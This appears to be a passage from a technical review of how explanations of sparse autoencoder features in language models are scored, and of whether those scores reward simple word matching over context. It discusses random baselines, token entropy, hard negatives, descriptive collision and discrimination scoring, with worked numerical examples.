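There is good evidence that particular words tend to appear in particular contexts. Ma and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning differs from direct answers in style as well as content, and uses words like "wait", "but" and "let" more often. A feature that is more active on reasoning could therefore be tracking the reasoning or the words. They would call it a genuine reasoning feature only if it is active on reasoning, stays inactive when the typical words appear in other text, and stays active when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but changes the words. The river bank and lender examples are simple versions of the last two tests.

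Whether the comparison texts separate words from contexts depends on who builds the test. Random texts seldom do, as with the bus stops, and Huang and colleagues work out the chance that they will expose an error. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the 2023 simulation test will notice only if "2001" turns up in one of its five random passages. If a share $p$ of passages contain it, the chance is

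$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

With one such passage in every thousand, the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time. If the tester deliberately included passages with "2001", the error would be obvious. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model writes new texts from the explanation and researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. Given the explanation "the word bank", a model might write about a river. But if it wrote only about money, the new texts would be no better than random ones at exposing the mistake.

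### The reply about scope

Defenders can reply that an explanation of when a feature is active is not meant to describe what the feature does. Bills and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2023, and Oikarinen and colleagues accept it on principle. Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation. How an activation affects the output is a different function, and may need a different explanation and test. They add that explanations of what activates a feature apply more widely, because researchers also want to describe combinations of neurons that have no direct effect on the output.

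This is a good reply to anyone who calls an explanation false because it omits the feature's effects. The explanation "active on the word primary" can be true even if steering the feature makes the model produce "school". But Oikarinen and colleagues accept that a feature's effects are as important as what activates it, and that an ideal explanation would cover both.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) reject the narrower scope. They say that the concept a feature represents depends on both what activates it and what it changes in the output. Their example is a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition and that promotes the idea of war. Someone who knew only what activates it might label it "business competition" and expect steering to produce text about business. Its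 activations and its effect on the output together suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Part of this disagreement is about wording. Activations can support the claim that a feature is "active on text about business competition". Saying that the feature "represents business competition" can easily suggest more, especially to someone choosing a feature to steer with. The defenders' reply works for the first wording, but it works for the second only if the reader knows that "represents" just means "is active on".

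The reply also doesn't solve the problem of lexical matching. The defenders say an explanation should describe when a feature is active, and "the word bank" gets this wrong for the financial feature. Bills and colleagues accepted that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since "they are simply describing a correlation".

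## Features that respond to particular tokens

The complaint that scores reward word matching matters less if most features really do respond to particular words. Explanation scores can't show how common these features are, so researchers have looked at what activates them. In some experiments, they have also randomised the network or the SAE to see whether the scores stay high.

### Measuring how lexical a feature is

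Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads across the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the definition in *TopK Language Models* (2025) comes to

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

The entropy is zero when all the activation falls on one token. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token has an equal share. The table gives three made-up features, using base-2 logarithms.

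| Where the activation falls | Token entropy |
|---|---|
| All on "papers" | 0 |
| Half on "papers", a quarter on "documents", a quarter on "forms" | 1.5 |
| Equally on eight different words | 3 |

For the middle feature, the sum is $0.5\times 1+0.25\times 2+0.25\times 2=1.5$.

Entropy is easy to compute, but it can be misleadingly high or low. Tokenizers usually treat "stop", "Stop" and "stop" with a space in front as three different tokens. A feature that responded equally to all three would have an entropy of 1.58, slightly more than the feature for papers, documents and forms. A more serious problem is that entropy ignores tokens where the feature is inactive. The "stop" feature is inactive on bus stops, but it has an entropy of zero, the same as a feature that is active on every "stop".

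*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a stricter definition that avoids this problem. It starts with neurons that only one to five tokens can activate, and keeps only the tokens that activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they appear. Those tokens must account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. The "stop" feature would fail because it is inactive on most uses of the word. In the largest, 66-billion-parameter model, 5,351 neurons passed, most of them responding to several forms of the same word. These are a small share of the model's neurons, but an explanation that names the word is right for them.

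Another approach is to test how well token identity alone predicts a feature's activations. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) does this with a lookup table that stores the highest activation seen on each token and predicts that value when the token reappears. Bills and colleagues used a similar table for their neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it stored the average activation on each token, and GPT-4 also wrote explanations from the table's top entries.

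For the "stop" feature, such a table would contain a positive number for "stop" and zero for everything else. It would get exactly the same simulation score as the explanation "the word stop", however often the text mentioned bus stops. An explanation has to score higher than the table before its score is evidence that it describes anything about context correctly. Bills and colleagues also used comparisons with token baselines to help find neurons that depend on context, including some that respond to similes.

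### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAE features from trained networks with features from networks that had learned little or nothing. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To randomise a model, they replaced its weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network), and in another they randomised those too. They also tested the models as they were before training.

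Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 sampled latents from each SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing, and the results were scored by AUROC. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The detection results were similar.

A control showed that the method does not give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues ran the trained network with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time, and scores fell to nearly 0.5. In the randomised networks, a word enters as the same list of numbers each time, even if the list is random. Each layer adds to that list rather than replacing it, so a trace of the word can survive to the layer where the SAE is applied. Heap and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but their entropy measurements fit this account. They computed entropy from the passages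 given to the explainer, which contain each latent's strongest activations. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks, but in the randomised networks it tended to be low, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

In the randomised versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents that responded to more tokens usually had explanations that scored worse. This pattern was weaker in the trained network, where some latents had high scores despite high entropy, meaning that their activation was spread over many tokens. Those latents are the best candidates for features with a meaning beyond a word, because a short explanation still predicts their activation. Many of the high scores in the randomised networks were probably fair, since the latents did respond to one or a few tokens. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found concepts the network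 learned.

The explainer's descriptions did not always identify token detectors as such. In a randomised network, one latent's strongest activations were all on "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". Llama described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. In an untrained network, a latent responded to "trainers" whether the text was about a tennis club, medical simulators or Asics shoes. Its explanation began by referring to people who train others. Naming the word would have been more accurate in both cases.

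In the smallest Pythia models, however, randomised networks scored relatively low, so the gap between them and the trained networks was wider. Heap and colleagues also note that in a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The size of the SAE may be part of the reason. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 latents for every number in the model's internal list, which is about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAE has enough latents to give each token its own. Heap and colleagues similarly speculate that latents become more specific as SAEs grow.

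The experiment doesn't rule out that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that it does. The experiment also relies mainly on fuzzing, which especially inflates the scores of explanations that identify the right token.

### Random SAEs on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and sampled 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A separate instance then judged 100 more passages, half activating and half random.

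An ordinary SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. An SAE whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points averaged 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

For explanation scores, this comparison is weaker than it looks because the scores depend on the encoder, which training could still change freely. The limit on the decoder was also fairly loose, requiring each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, a direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of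 only about 0.02.

The version with a random encoder, in which training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder, is a better test of explanation scores. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. A random direction in a trained network's activations can therefore produce a feature that a short description predicts fairly well, but most of these latents scored no higher than 0.7, which is below the ordinary SAE's average. Korznikov and colleagues don't report token entropy, so we can't tell how many of the latents above 0.7 were word detectors. Their examples from the partly random SAEs include explanations such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", which could describe either a concept or a list of words.

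Randomising the decoder had a clearer effect on an editing test, which does measure causal role. In this test, researchers copy latent values from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72, the one with the loosely restricted decoder 0.73, and the one with a completely random decoder about 0.56.

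### Inserting words into unrelated text

Random baselines don't show what a particular feature of a trained model needs in order to become active. Ma and colleagues tested this for features that researchers might take to represent reasoning. Of their three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, they began with the one about typical words in other text, which they tested by inserting tokens:

1. They took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage.
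2. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. The top 100 became the candidates.
3. For each candidate, they listed the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning passages.
4. They inserted a few of these into 500 general passages, usually three tokens at a time, and compared the activations with those on 500 unaltered passages, again using Cohen's $d$.

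The tokens were inserted in eight ways, such as putting them at the front, scattering them through the passage or replacing existing words. Each feature was classified by whichever method had the largest effect. The main experiments covered 100 candidate features in each of 14 configurations, for a total of 1,400 tests. Each configuration combined a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts.

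| Largest effect of inserting the tokens | Share of all 1,400 tests | Range across the 14 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Large, $d$ of at least 0.8 | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium, 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small, 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues combine the first three rows and report that inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates. They give this range for all 22 of their configurations, but it matches only the main 14. Including the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, widens the range to 43–96%.

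A small effect does not mean that the words explain the feature. If activations followed two bell curves of equal width, a random altered passage would have a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time at a $d$ of 0.2, and 71% of the time at 0.8. When only large effects are counted, the range for the main configurations falls to between 23% and 66%. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of candidates showed large effects.

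Chance alone is unlikely to produce a $d$ of 0.2, even when the best of eight methods is chosen. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2/500}\approx 0.06$, so a feature with no real response would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight tries less than 1% of the time. The choice matters more for interpreting the result, because some of the methods insert phrases of two or three tokens, and a phrase can carry context with it. Inserting "don't stop" into a random passage would activate the "stop" feature without showing that it responds to every "stop". Ma and colleagues also compared the altered passages with unaltered ones, not with passages that contained arbitrary extra tokens, so the disruption itself could account for part of the effect. Still, single tokens did seem to be enough in many cases, since putting tokens at the front worked best for about 70% of features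 in the one configuration where they compared the methods.

In that configuration, on Gemma 3 12B, median activation was 26 on general text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning text, so in a typical case the inserted words closed less than half of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558. By that measure, the inserted words seem to account for nearly all of the difference, but the averages depend heavily on a small number of very strong activations.

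The percentages are also weak evidence about SAE features in general, because the candidates were the features that differed most between two kinds of text. In the Gemma models, they were 100 out of 16,384 features. The reasoning passages had their own style and vocabulary, so this selection favours features that respond to wording. The small overlap between the candidates from the two collections of reasoning texts is some evidence of this. A feature for reasoning in general should probably appear on both lists of 100 candidates, but for the same layer of a Gemma 3 model, the lists had only 11 to 32 features in common.

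### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues examined 248 candidate features from the main experiments that did not respond to inserted tokens. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and asked the model to guess the pattern. The model then wrote non-reasoning text that fit its guess, and paraphrased the reasoning passages without using their original wording. A non-reasoning text counted against the feature if it produced an activation above half of the highest value on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. The process ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

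None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One was active on reasoning that dealt with the parts of a problem one at a time. Gemini generated the hypothesis that this feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. A passage it generated about wrapping plates separately before a move activated the feature strongly, but calculations paraphrased without those words did not.

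This is good evidence against simple labels such as "reasoning", but because none of the 248 features passed, it is unclear whether any feature could have. Gemini could keep looking for failures over several rounds, and it also made the final classification. The experiments did not include a feature already known to track reasoning, so they did not show that passing was possible. Some counterexamples are also debatable. The passage about the plates sets out a plan in order, which someone could reasonably call reasoning. In another case, the original passage works out which operation a problem about stickers needs, while the paraphrase states that it is subtraction. Ma and colleagues accept that some features may respond to both reasoning and its typical words, and that reasoning may be spread over many features.

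They also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the candidates, which lowered its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 38% to between 14% and 33%. Features that respond to typical phrases can therefore still affect the model's answers, although pushing them to twice their highest recorded activation may simply have disrupted the model.

### Why sparse codes might favour words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up the typical words of a behaviour more easily than the behaviour itself. They write the model's internal state during reasoning as

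$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. SAE training penalizes activation at a rate of $\lambda$, which in this model reduces every latent by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The penalty reduces the cue only once, but it reduces the rest of the reasoning in every direction, and if there are many directions, most of the pieces are small enough to be set to zero. According to the theorem, the part that remains shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

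Suppose that the cue and the rest of the reasoning are equally strong, with $a=b=1$, and that $\lambda=0.4$. The cue always keeps 64% of its squared length. The formula in the proof gives these averages for the rest:

| Directions the reasoning is spread over | Share of its squared length that survives |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% |

The theorem explains why a sparse code would keep something stable and lose something that varies, but it does not show that the stable part must be a word. If all reasoning shared one abstract direction, then by the same mathematics the code would preserve that direction just as well as it preserves "wait". The model assumes that no such direction exists, which is an empirical question for real networks. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments, and it can support little more than that.

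### A census of randomly chosen features

Researchers need to sample features at random to estimate how common non-lexical features are. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Token Scale* with SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. They drew 1,000 latents from each dictionary of 65,536 and, for each latent, checked ten strongly activating passages from different documents. A latent passed if at least six of the ten passages shared a stable concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

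In an ordinary SAE, 17.2% of the 1,000 sampled latents passed, with a margin of error of a little over two percentage points. The other 83% were not necessarily word detectors, because a latent also failed if its passages had nothing clear in common. The census covers a single layer of one model and depends on what the judge counts as a concept, but it suggests that roughly one in six features in a standard SAE of this kind has a clear meaning beyond the wording.

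The share was about twice as high, at 34.8%, in an SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on averages over 32 to 512 tokens instead of individual tokens. One word contributes little to an average over 128 tokens, so a latent that depends on a single word is less useful for reconstructing that average. The way researchers train an SAE therefore partly determines how lexical its features are.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether features could detect reasoning without its usual words. One kind was backtracking, where a writer drops one approach and tries another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the word but no backtracking. For each SAE, they chose the feature that best detected backtracking and fixed its threshold before the test. With the cue words removed, the feature from the SAE trained on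 averages still detected 66% of the backtracking passages. This weakens the case that no SAE feature could pass a test like Ma and colleagues' paraphrases.

One of the two token-level SAEs had the best results of all on the original reasoning passages. After Wang and colleagues removed the cue words, the features from both SAEs detected less than 5% of the same passages. An explanation that called such a feature "backtracking" could still score well on ordinary text, because the cue words and backtracking usually appear together there.

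## How the choice of comparison texts decides the score

A feature that depends on cue words such as "wait" can be mistaken for a backtracking feature unless the test includes texts with the words but no backtracking, or backtracking without the words. Most tests choose their comparison texts at random, which rarely turns up such texts. Researchers have tried several ways of finding them, and explanations that looked good on random texts have generally scored lower on these.

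### Why random texts miss rare mistakes

Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on "2000" but not on "2001", although its explanation includes both years. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that five random passages will include one that reveals the mistake.

With more random passages, the mistake is more likely to show up, but each instance lowers the score less. The table shows this for a detection test in which the scorer makes no other mistakes.

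| Random passages in the test | Chance that at least one contains "2001" | Loss of balanced accuracy if exactly one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0005 |

The average loss is half the share of random passages that the explanation wrongly covers. Here the loss is 0.0005, which is too small to matter. A longer test would measure it more precisely but wouldn't increase it.

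Random passages can expose an explanation that wrongly covers something common. The explanation about linking verbs scored 0.43 on detection because nearly every passage contains a linking verb. But most SAE latents are much more selective. Paulo and colleagues report that most of theirs are active in less than 0.1% of the data, and conclude that random texts can't show whether a latent responds to a token in general or only in a certain context.

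*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence of how many explanations are too broad. It describes an informal check in which language models turned the explanations of some SAE features into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a program can match exactly. About half of the explanations were nearly perfect, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A regular expression can match wording but not meaning, so the check suits features that respond to particular words, and the proportion could be quite different for other features.

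The way researchers assemble the texts also affects the score. When Chen joined snippets from a feature to snippets from other features, the same scorer's average score was 0.146 higher than on natural passages.

### Building the test from the explanation

Huang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by looking for texts that the explanation covers, whether or not such texts are common. They treated an explanation $E$ as standing for a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$. The explanation is correct if the neuron's activation $a(q)$ is above zero on exactly the strings $q$ in that set. On a collection of test strings $Q$, this gives

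$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\{q\in Q: q\in[\![E]\!],\ a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q\in Q: q\in[\![E]\!]\}|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|\{q\in Q: q\in[\![E]\!],\ a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q\in Q: a(q)>0\}|}$$

For the neuron that responds only to "2000", about half of the test strings would contain "2001", so precision would be about 0.5.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's summary had counted just over 1,000.) For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that it covered and wrote a sentence around each one. To find activations that the explanation missed, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. If an explanation was about spelling, they used a program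 to decide instead, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the individual letters in a token as input. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the explanations did contain information about their own neurons. But the neuron was inactive in about 36% of the sentences that contained what its explanation described.

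One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". It was active on weekdays after "on", but also on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and it tended to be inactive on weekdays elsewhere, such as a "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. The explanation described the words that usually follow "on" but left out the requirement that they follow it. Critics of word matching have this mistake in mind, and a high simulation score did not rule it out.

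Another explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as the pandemic having a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded about as strongly to the large changes as to the small ones. The researchers also read 100 explanations that had missed some activations, and in at least six, the missed words were opposites of those described. Most of the other missed activations formed coherent concepts unrelated to the explanation.

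The low recall therefore seems to come mainly from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The test's stricter standard also lowers recall, because it counts every activation above zero, while simulation gives most weight to strong activations. Precision is better evidence of whether explanations are too broad. It was 0.78 for explanations about the form of words and 0.62 for the rest, which suggests that GPT-4 described spelling more reliably than meaning.

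Selection probably explains part of the gap between these results and the original scores. Each simulation score came from only ten passages, and the sample included only neurons whose explanations had scored very well on them. Some of those explanations will have scored well by chance, and would probably have scored lower on any new test.

Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar explanations by training a small classifier on each group's activations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. With random neurons from the same layer, it rose from 0.29 to 0.69, so the explanations added little with 16 neurons.

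### What the correlation of −0.1 shows

Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. It is tempting to conclude that simulation scores say nothing about accuracy, but all of these explanations had scores between 0.8 and 1. A correlation usually shrinks when one of the two measures covers only a narrow range. If $r$ is the correlation across all neurons, and $u$ is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread across all neurons, the standard formula for the correlation within the group is

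$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation across all neurons were 0.6 and the selected scores had a fifth of the full spread, the correlation within the selected group would be only 0.15. With 300 neurons, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. That is still below 0.15, but noise in either measure would bring the expected correlation closer to zero.

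Simulation scores are noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same SAE features with different random draws of activating passages and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For simulation, the estimated share was slightly below zero on both of their models, so a feature's score on one draw gave almost no information about its score on the next. The share was a little higher for detection, which they tested against random comparison texts, at 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other. Those experiments used SAE features rather than GPT-2 XL's neurons, but the short simulation tests of 2023 probably had a similar problem.

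The correlation of −0.1 is therefore good evidence that a score of 0.95 is no safer than 0.82, but weak evidence about whether 0.82 is better than 0.2. Settling that would require running the same test on explanations with low scores. The average precision of 0.64 doesn't depend on the correlation and is the more important result.

Other researchers have built tests from the explanation. EleutherAI asked a model to write ten texts for each of 300 explanations and found that, for a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the ten texts activated the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) treats such failures as a sign that an explanation is too broad, incomplete or made up, and uses them to train a better explainer.

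### Shared words and shared topics

A comparison text can resemble an activating text because it uses the same word or because it is about the same thing. Each kind of resemblance exposes different mistakes in an explanation. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only when it means a financial institution. One explainer calls it "the word bank", another calls it "money and finance", and a third describes it correctly. The table shows the balanced accuracy of each explanation, assuming that the scorer applies it correctly and that the random texts mention neither banks nor money.

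| Comparison texts | "The word bank" | "Money and finance" | "Bank in its financial sense" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same word, other topic: "We had lunch on the river bank" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same topic, other words: "She paid off her credit card" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half of each kind | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Texts about credit cards would count as hard negatives because they are close in meaning to the activating texts. But an explanation that only names a word would still pass a test full of them. Testing whether a score rewards word matching requires comparison texts that contain the word.

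### Texts from neighbouring features

The SAE can supply hard negatives. Large SAEs often split a concept between several features with similar decoder directions, so texts that activate one of them are near misses for another. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 and called it neighbour scoring. For each feature, it took strongly activating passages from the ten features with the most similar decoder directions and used them as the comparison texts in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from more than 80% to about chance, then rose again when the comparison texts came from less similar features.

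EleutherAI warned that similar features are often active on the same passages, and it had not removed the overlaps. Some of the "non-activating" texts may therefore have activated the feature after all, and the scorer would lose marks for being right. A simple calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the scorer answers yes to 80% of the activating passages and 20% of the random ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. If a share $q$ of the neighbours' passages really do activate the feature, and the others are as easy as random text, balanced accuracy becomes

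$$\tfrac12\big(1+0.8-[0.8q+0.2(1-q)]\big)=0.8-0.3q$$

If half of the passages were mislabelled, the score would still be 0.65, and it would fall to 0.5 only if all of them were. So unless the overlap was nearly complete, many of the explanations must also have been too broad to distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

Later tests deal with the overlap by checking the feature's own activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes its harder comparison texts only from passages where a feature with a similar decoder direction is active and the tested feature is not.

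*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) selects near misses by the feature's activation, without looking at neighbours. Each test has 20 activating passages, 10 passages in which the activation is zero throughout, and 10 near misses, in which the activation rises but stays below the threshold for counting as active. An explanation that covered every activating passage and every near miss, but none of the zero-activation passages, would score 0.75. An explanation that covered every activating passage and half of each comparison group would get the same score. The two groups therefore need separate scores to show which mistake an explanation makes.

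Researchers can also look for similar sentences rather than similar features. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose similar sentences for comparison to make false explanations easier to detect. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. In the bank example, similar sentences should show that "money and finance" is wrong. Whether they also show that "the word bank" is wrong depends on whether they happen to contain the word.

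Better comparison texts can't expose every mistake. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes 80 artificial features, half lexical and half contextual, each strongly active in one kind of scene, moderately active in another and inactive in a third. For each feature, one explanation ranks the scenes correctly and another swaps the strong and moderate ones. Both correctly identify which scenes activate the feature, so a scorer that applies them correctly and answers only yes or no will give them the same score on any set of texts.

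### One label for many features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) starts from a different problem, descriptive collision. An explanation can be true of a feature and also of a hundred others, so a reader can't tell from it which feature it describes.

McCann analyses 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, using labels that human experts wrote and that Marks and colleagues released with their work on feature circuits. (McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747, and the paper mentions only one duplicate.) The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 82% of them share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features across 18 combinations of layer and model component.

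McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Picking one of 722 features at random takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.5$ bits. If a label $a$ belongs to $n_a$ features, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to identify the feature, so the average remaining uncertainty is

$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a\approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

This is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" contributes $\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101\approx 0.93$ bits, or about a third of the total.

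These figures are probably a poor guide to SAEs in general. Most of the common labels concern grammatical number or gender, and McCann acknowledges that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual region. A random sample of features would be more varied. The labels are also very short, averaging three words. McCann expects machine-written explanations to collide even more often, but has not measured this. Explanations like those of Paulo and colleagues are whole phrases with several qualifications, so exact repeats seem less likely, although many could still mean nearly the same thing.

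Some of the shared labels may also be correct, because features in different layers can carry the same information forward. McCann accepts that this kind of repetition may be harmless. But the experts' notes show that other shared labels are too broad. The experts describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or scientific writing, and others as predicting words like "are" and "were".

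### McCann's proposition

McCann proves that detection scores cannot reveal a collision between two features that have the same explanation and are active on exactly the same test texts. Any score that depends only on the explanation and on which texts activate the feature must be the same for both, because its inputs are identical.

The condition is a problem because if two features are active on exactly the same texts, an explanation of when they are active ought to be the same for both. The features may still affect the output differently, but that is the separate problem of causal role. McCann grants that the condition is strong, but argues that features with the same label will at least tend to be active on similar texts, because an expert would otherwise have labelled them differently.

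That argument doesn't work well for "plural nouns". Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns everywhere and another only on those in algebra. Most random passages contain a plural noun, so a scorer given the explanation "plural nouns" would wrongly answer yes to most of the comparison texts for the algebra feature. The algebra feature's detection score would be close to chance, while the general feature's could be high. Ordinary detection would therefore separate the two features without any hard negatives. The result would be different for a rare word, as it is for "stop".

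The paper shows that people give many features the same label and that a score for one feature doesn't test whether its label fits others. But McCann ran no scorer, so the paper doesn't show how high the 101 features would score in practice.

### Discrimination scoring

As a remedy, McCann proposes testing whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from the features most like it. The procedure for a feature $f$ is as follows.

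1. Record which texts in a reference corpus activate each feature.
2. Choose the $k$ features whose activating texts overlap most with those of $f$. The measure of overlap is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each of these neighbours $g$, draw pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.
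4. Give a judge the explanation of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.

The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to $t^+$, averaged over the neighbours:

$$S_{\text{disc}}=\frac1k\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big]$$

An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. If the "bank" feature's neighbour is active on river banks, "the word bank" scores about 0.5 and "bank in its financial sense" scores 1. If the neighbour is active on credit cards, "the word bank" also scores 1, because only $t^+$ contains the word. Discrimination scoring therefore penalises a word-level explanation only when at least one of the neighbours responds to the same word in another context.

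The procedure improves on EleutherAI's version by excluding every text on which both features are active. But it cannot score two features that are active on exactly the same texts, which is the case McCann's own proposition covers, because no $t^+$ or $t^-$ exists. The formula also needs a judge that gives graded probabilities. A judge that answered only yes or no would often produce ties, which the formula as written counts as failures, so an explanation that fitted both features would score close to zero rather than 0.5.

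With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge has to read 64 texts. McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much work as a single detection score, but Paulo and colleagues' main detection test already uses 200 texts per feature, so the judging would be practical by that standard. Finding the neighbours in a dictionary with millions of features would take extra work.

McCann also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, so the score for "plural nouns" would be divided by 101. This needs no new judging, but it is much less convincing because it penalises a correct explanation as heavily as a wrong one, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by varying its wording.

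### The same word in different contexts

The most direct way to detect an explanation that only tracks a word is to test it on text where the word appears but the feature should be inactive. Minegishi and colleagues' sentence pairs, such as the two about "space", contain suitable examples.

Minegishi and colleagues used F1 to rank SAEs with different activation functions, and the standard ReLU ranked above two newer kinds. This ranking needs some care because F1 favours word detectors. An SAE that had one latent for each word and ignored context would use the same latent for both sentences in every pair, which is right for the 556 pairs with the same meaning and wrong for the other 556. Its accuracy would be 0.50, but its F1 would be 0.67 because it would never miss a pair with the same meaning. An SAE that used a different latent every time would also have an accuracy of 0.50, but its F1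 would be zero.

Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs in which the SAE uses different latents, is a better guide to sensitivity to context. It was higher for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, than for SAEs trained elsewhere in the same layer. By default, the SAEs were trained on text from the same collection as the test, so the results may be less typical of SAEs trained on general web text. The study also tested latents without scoring any explanations.

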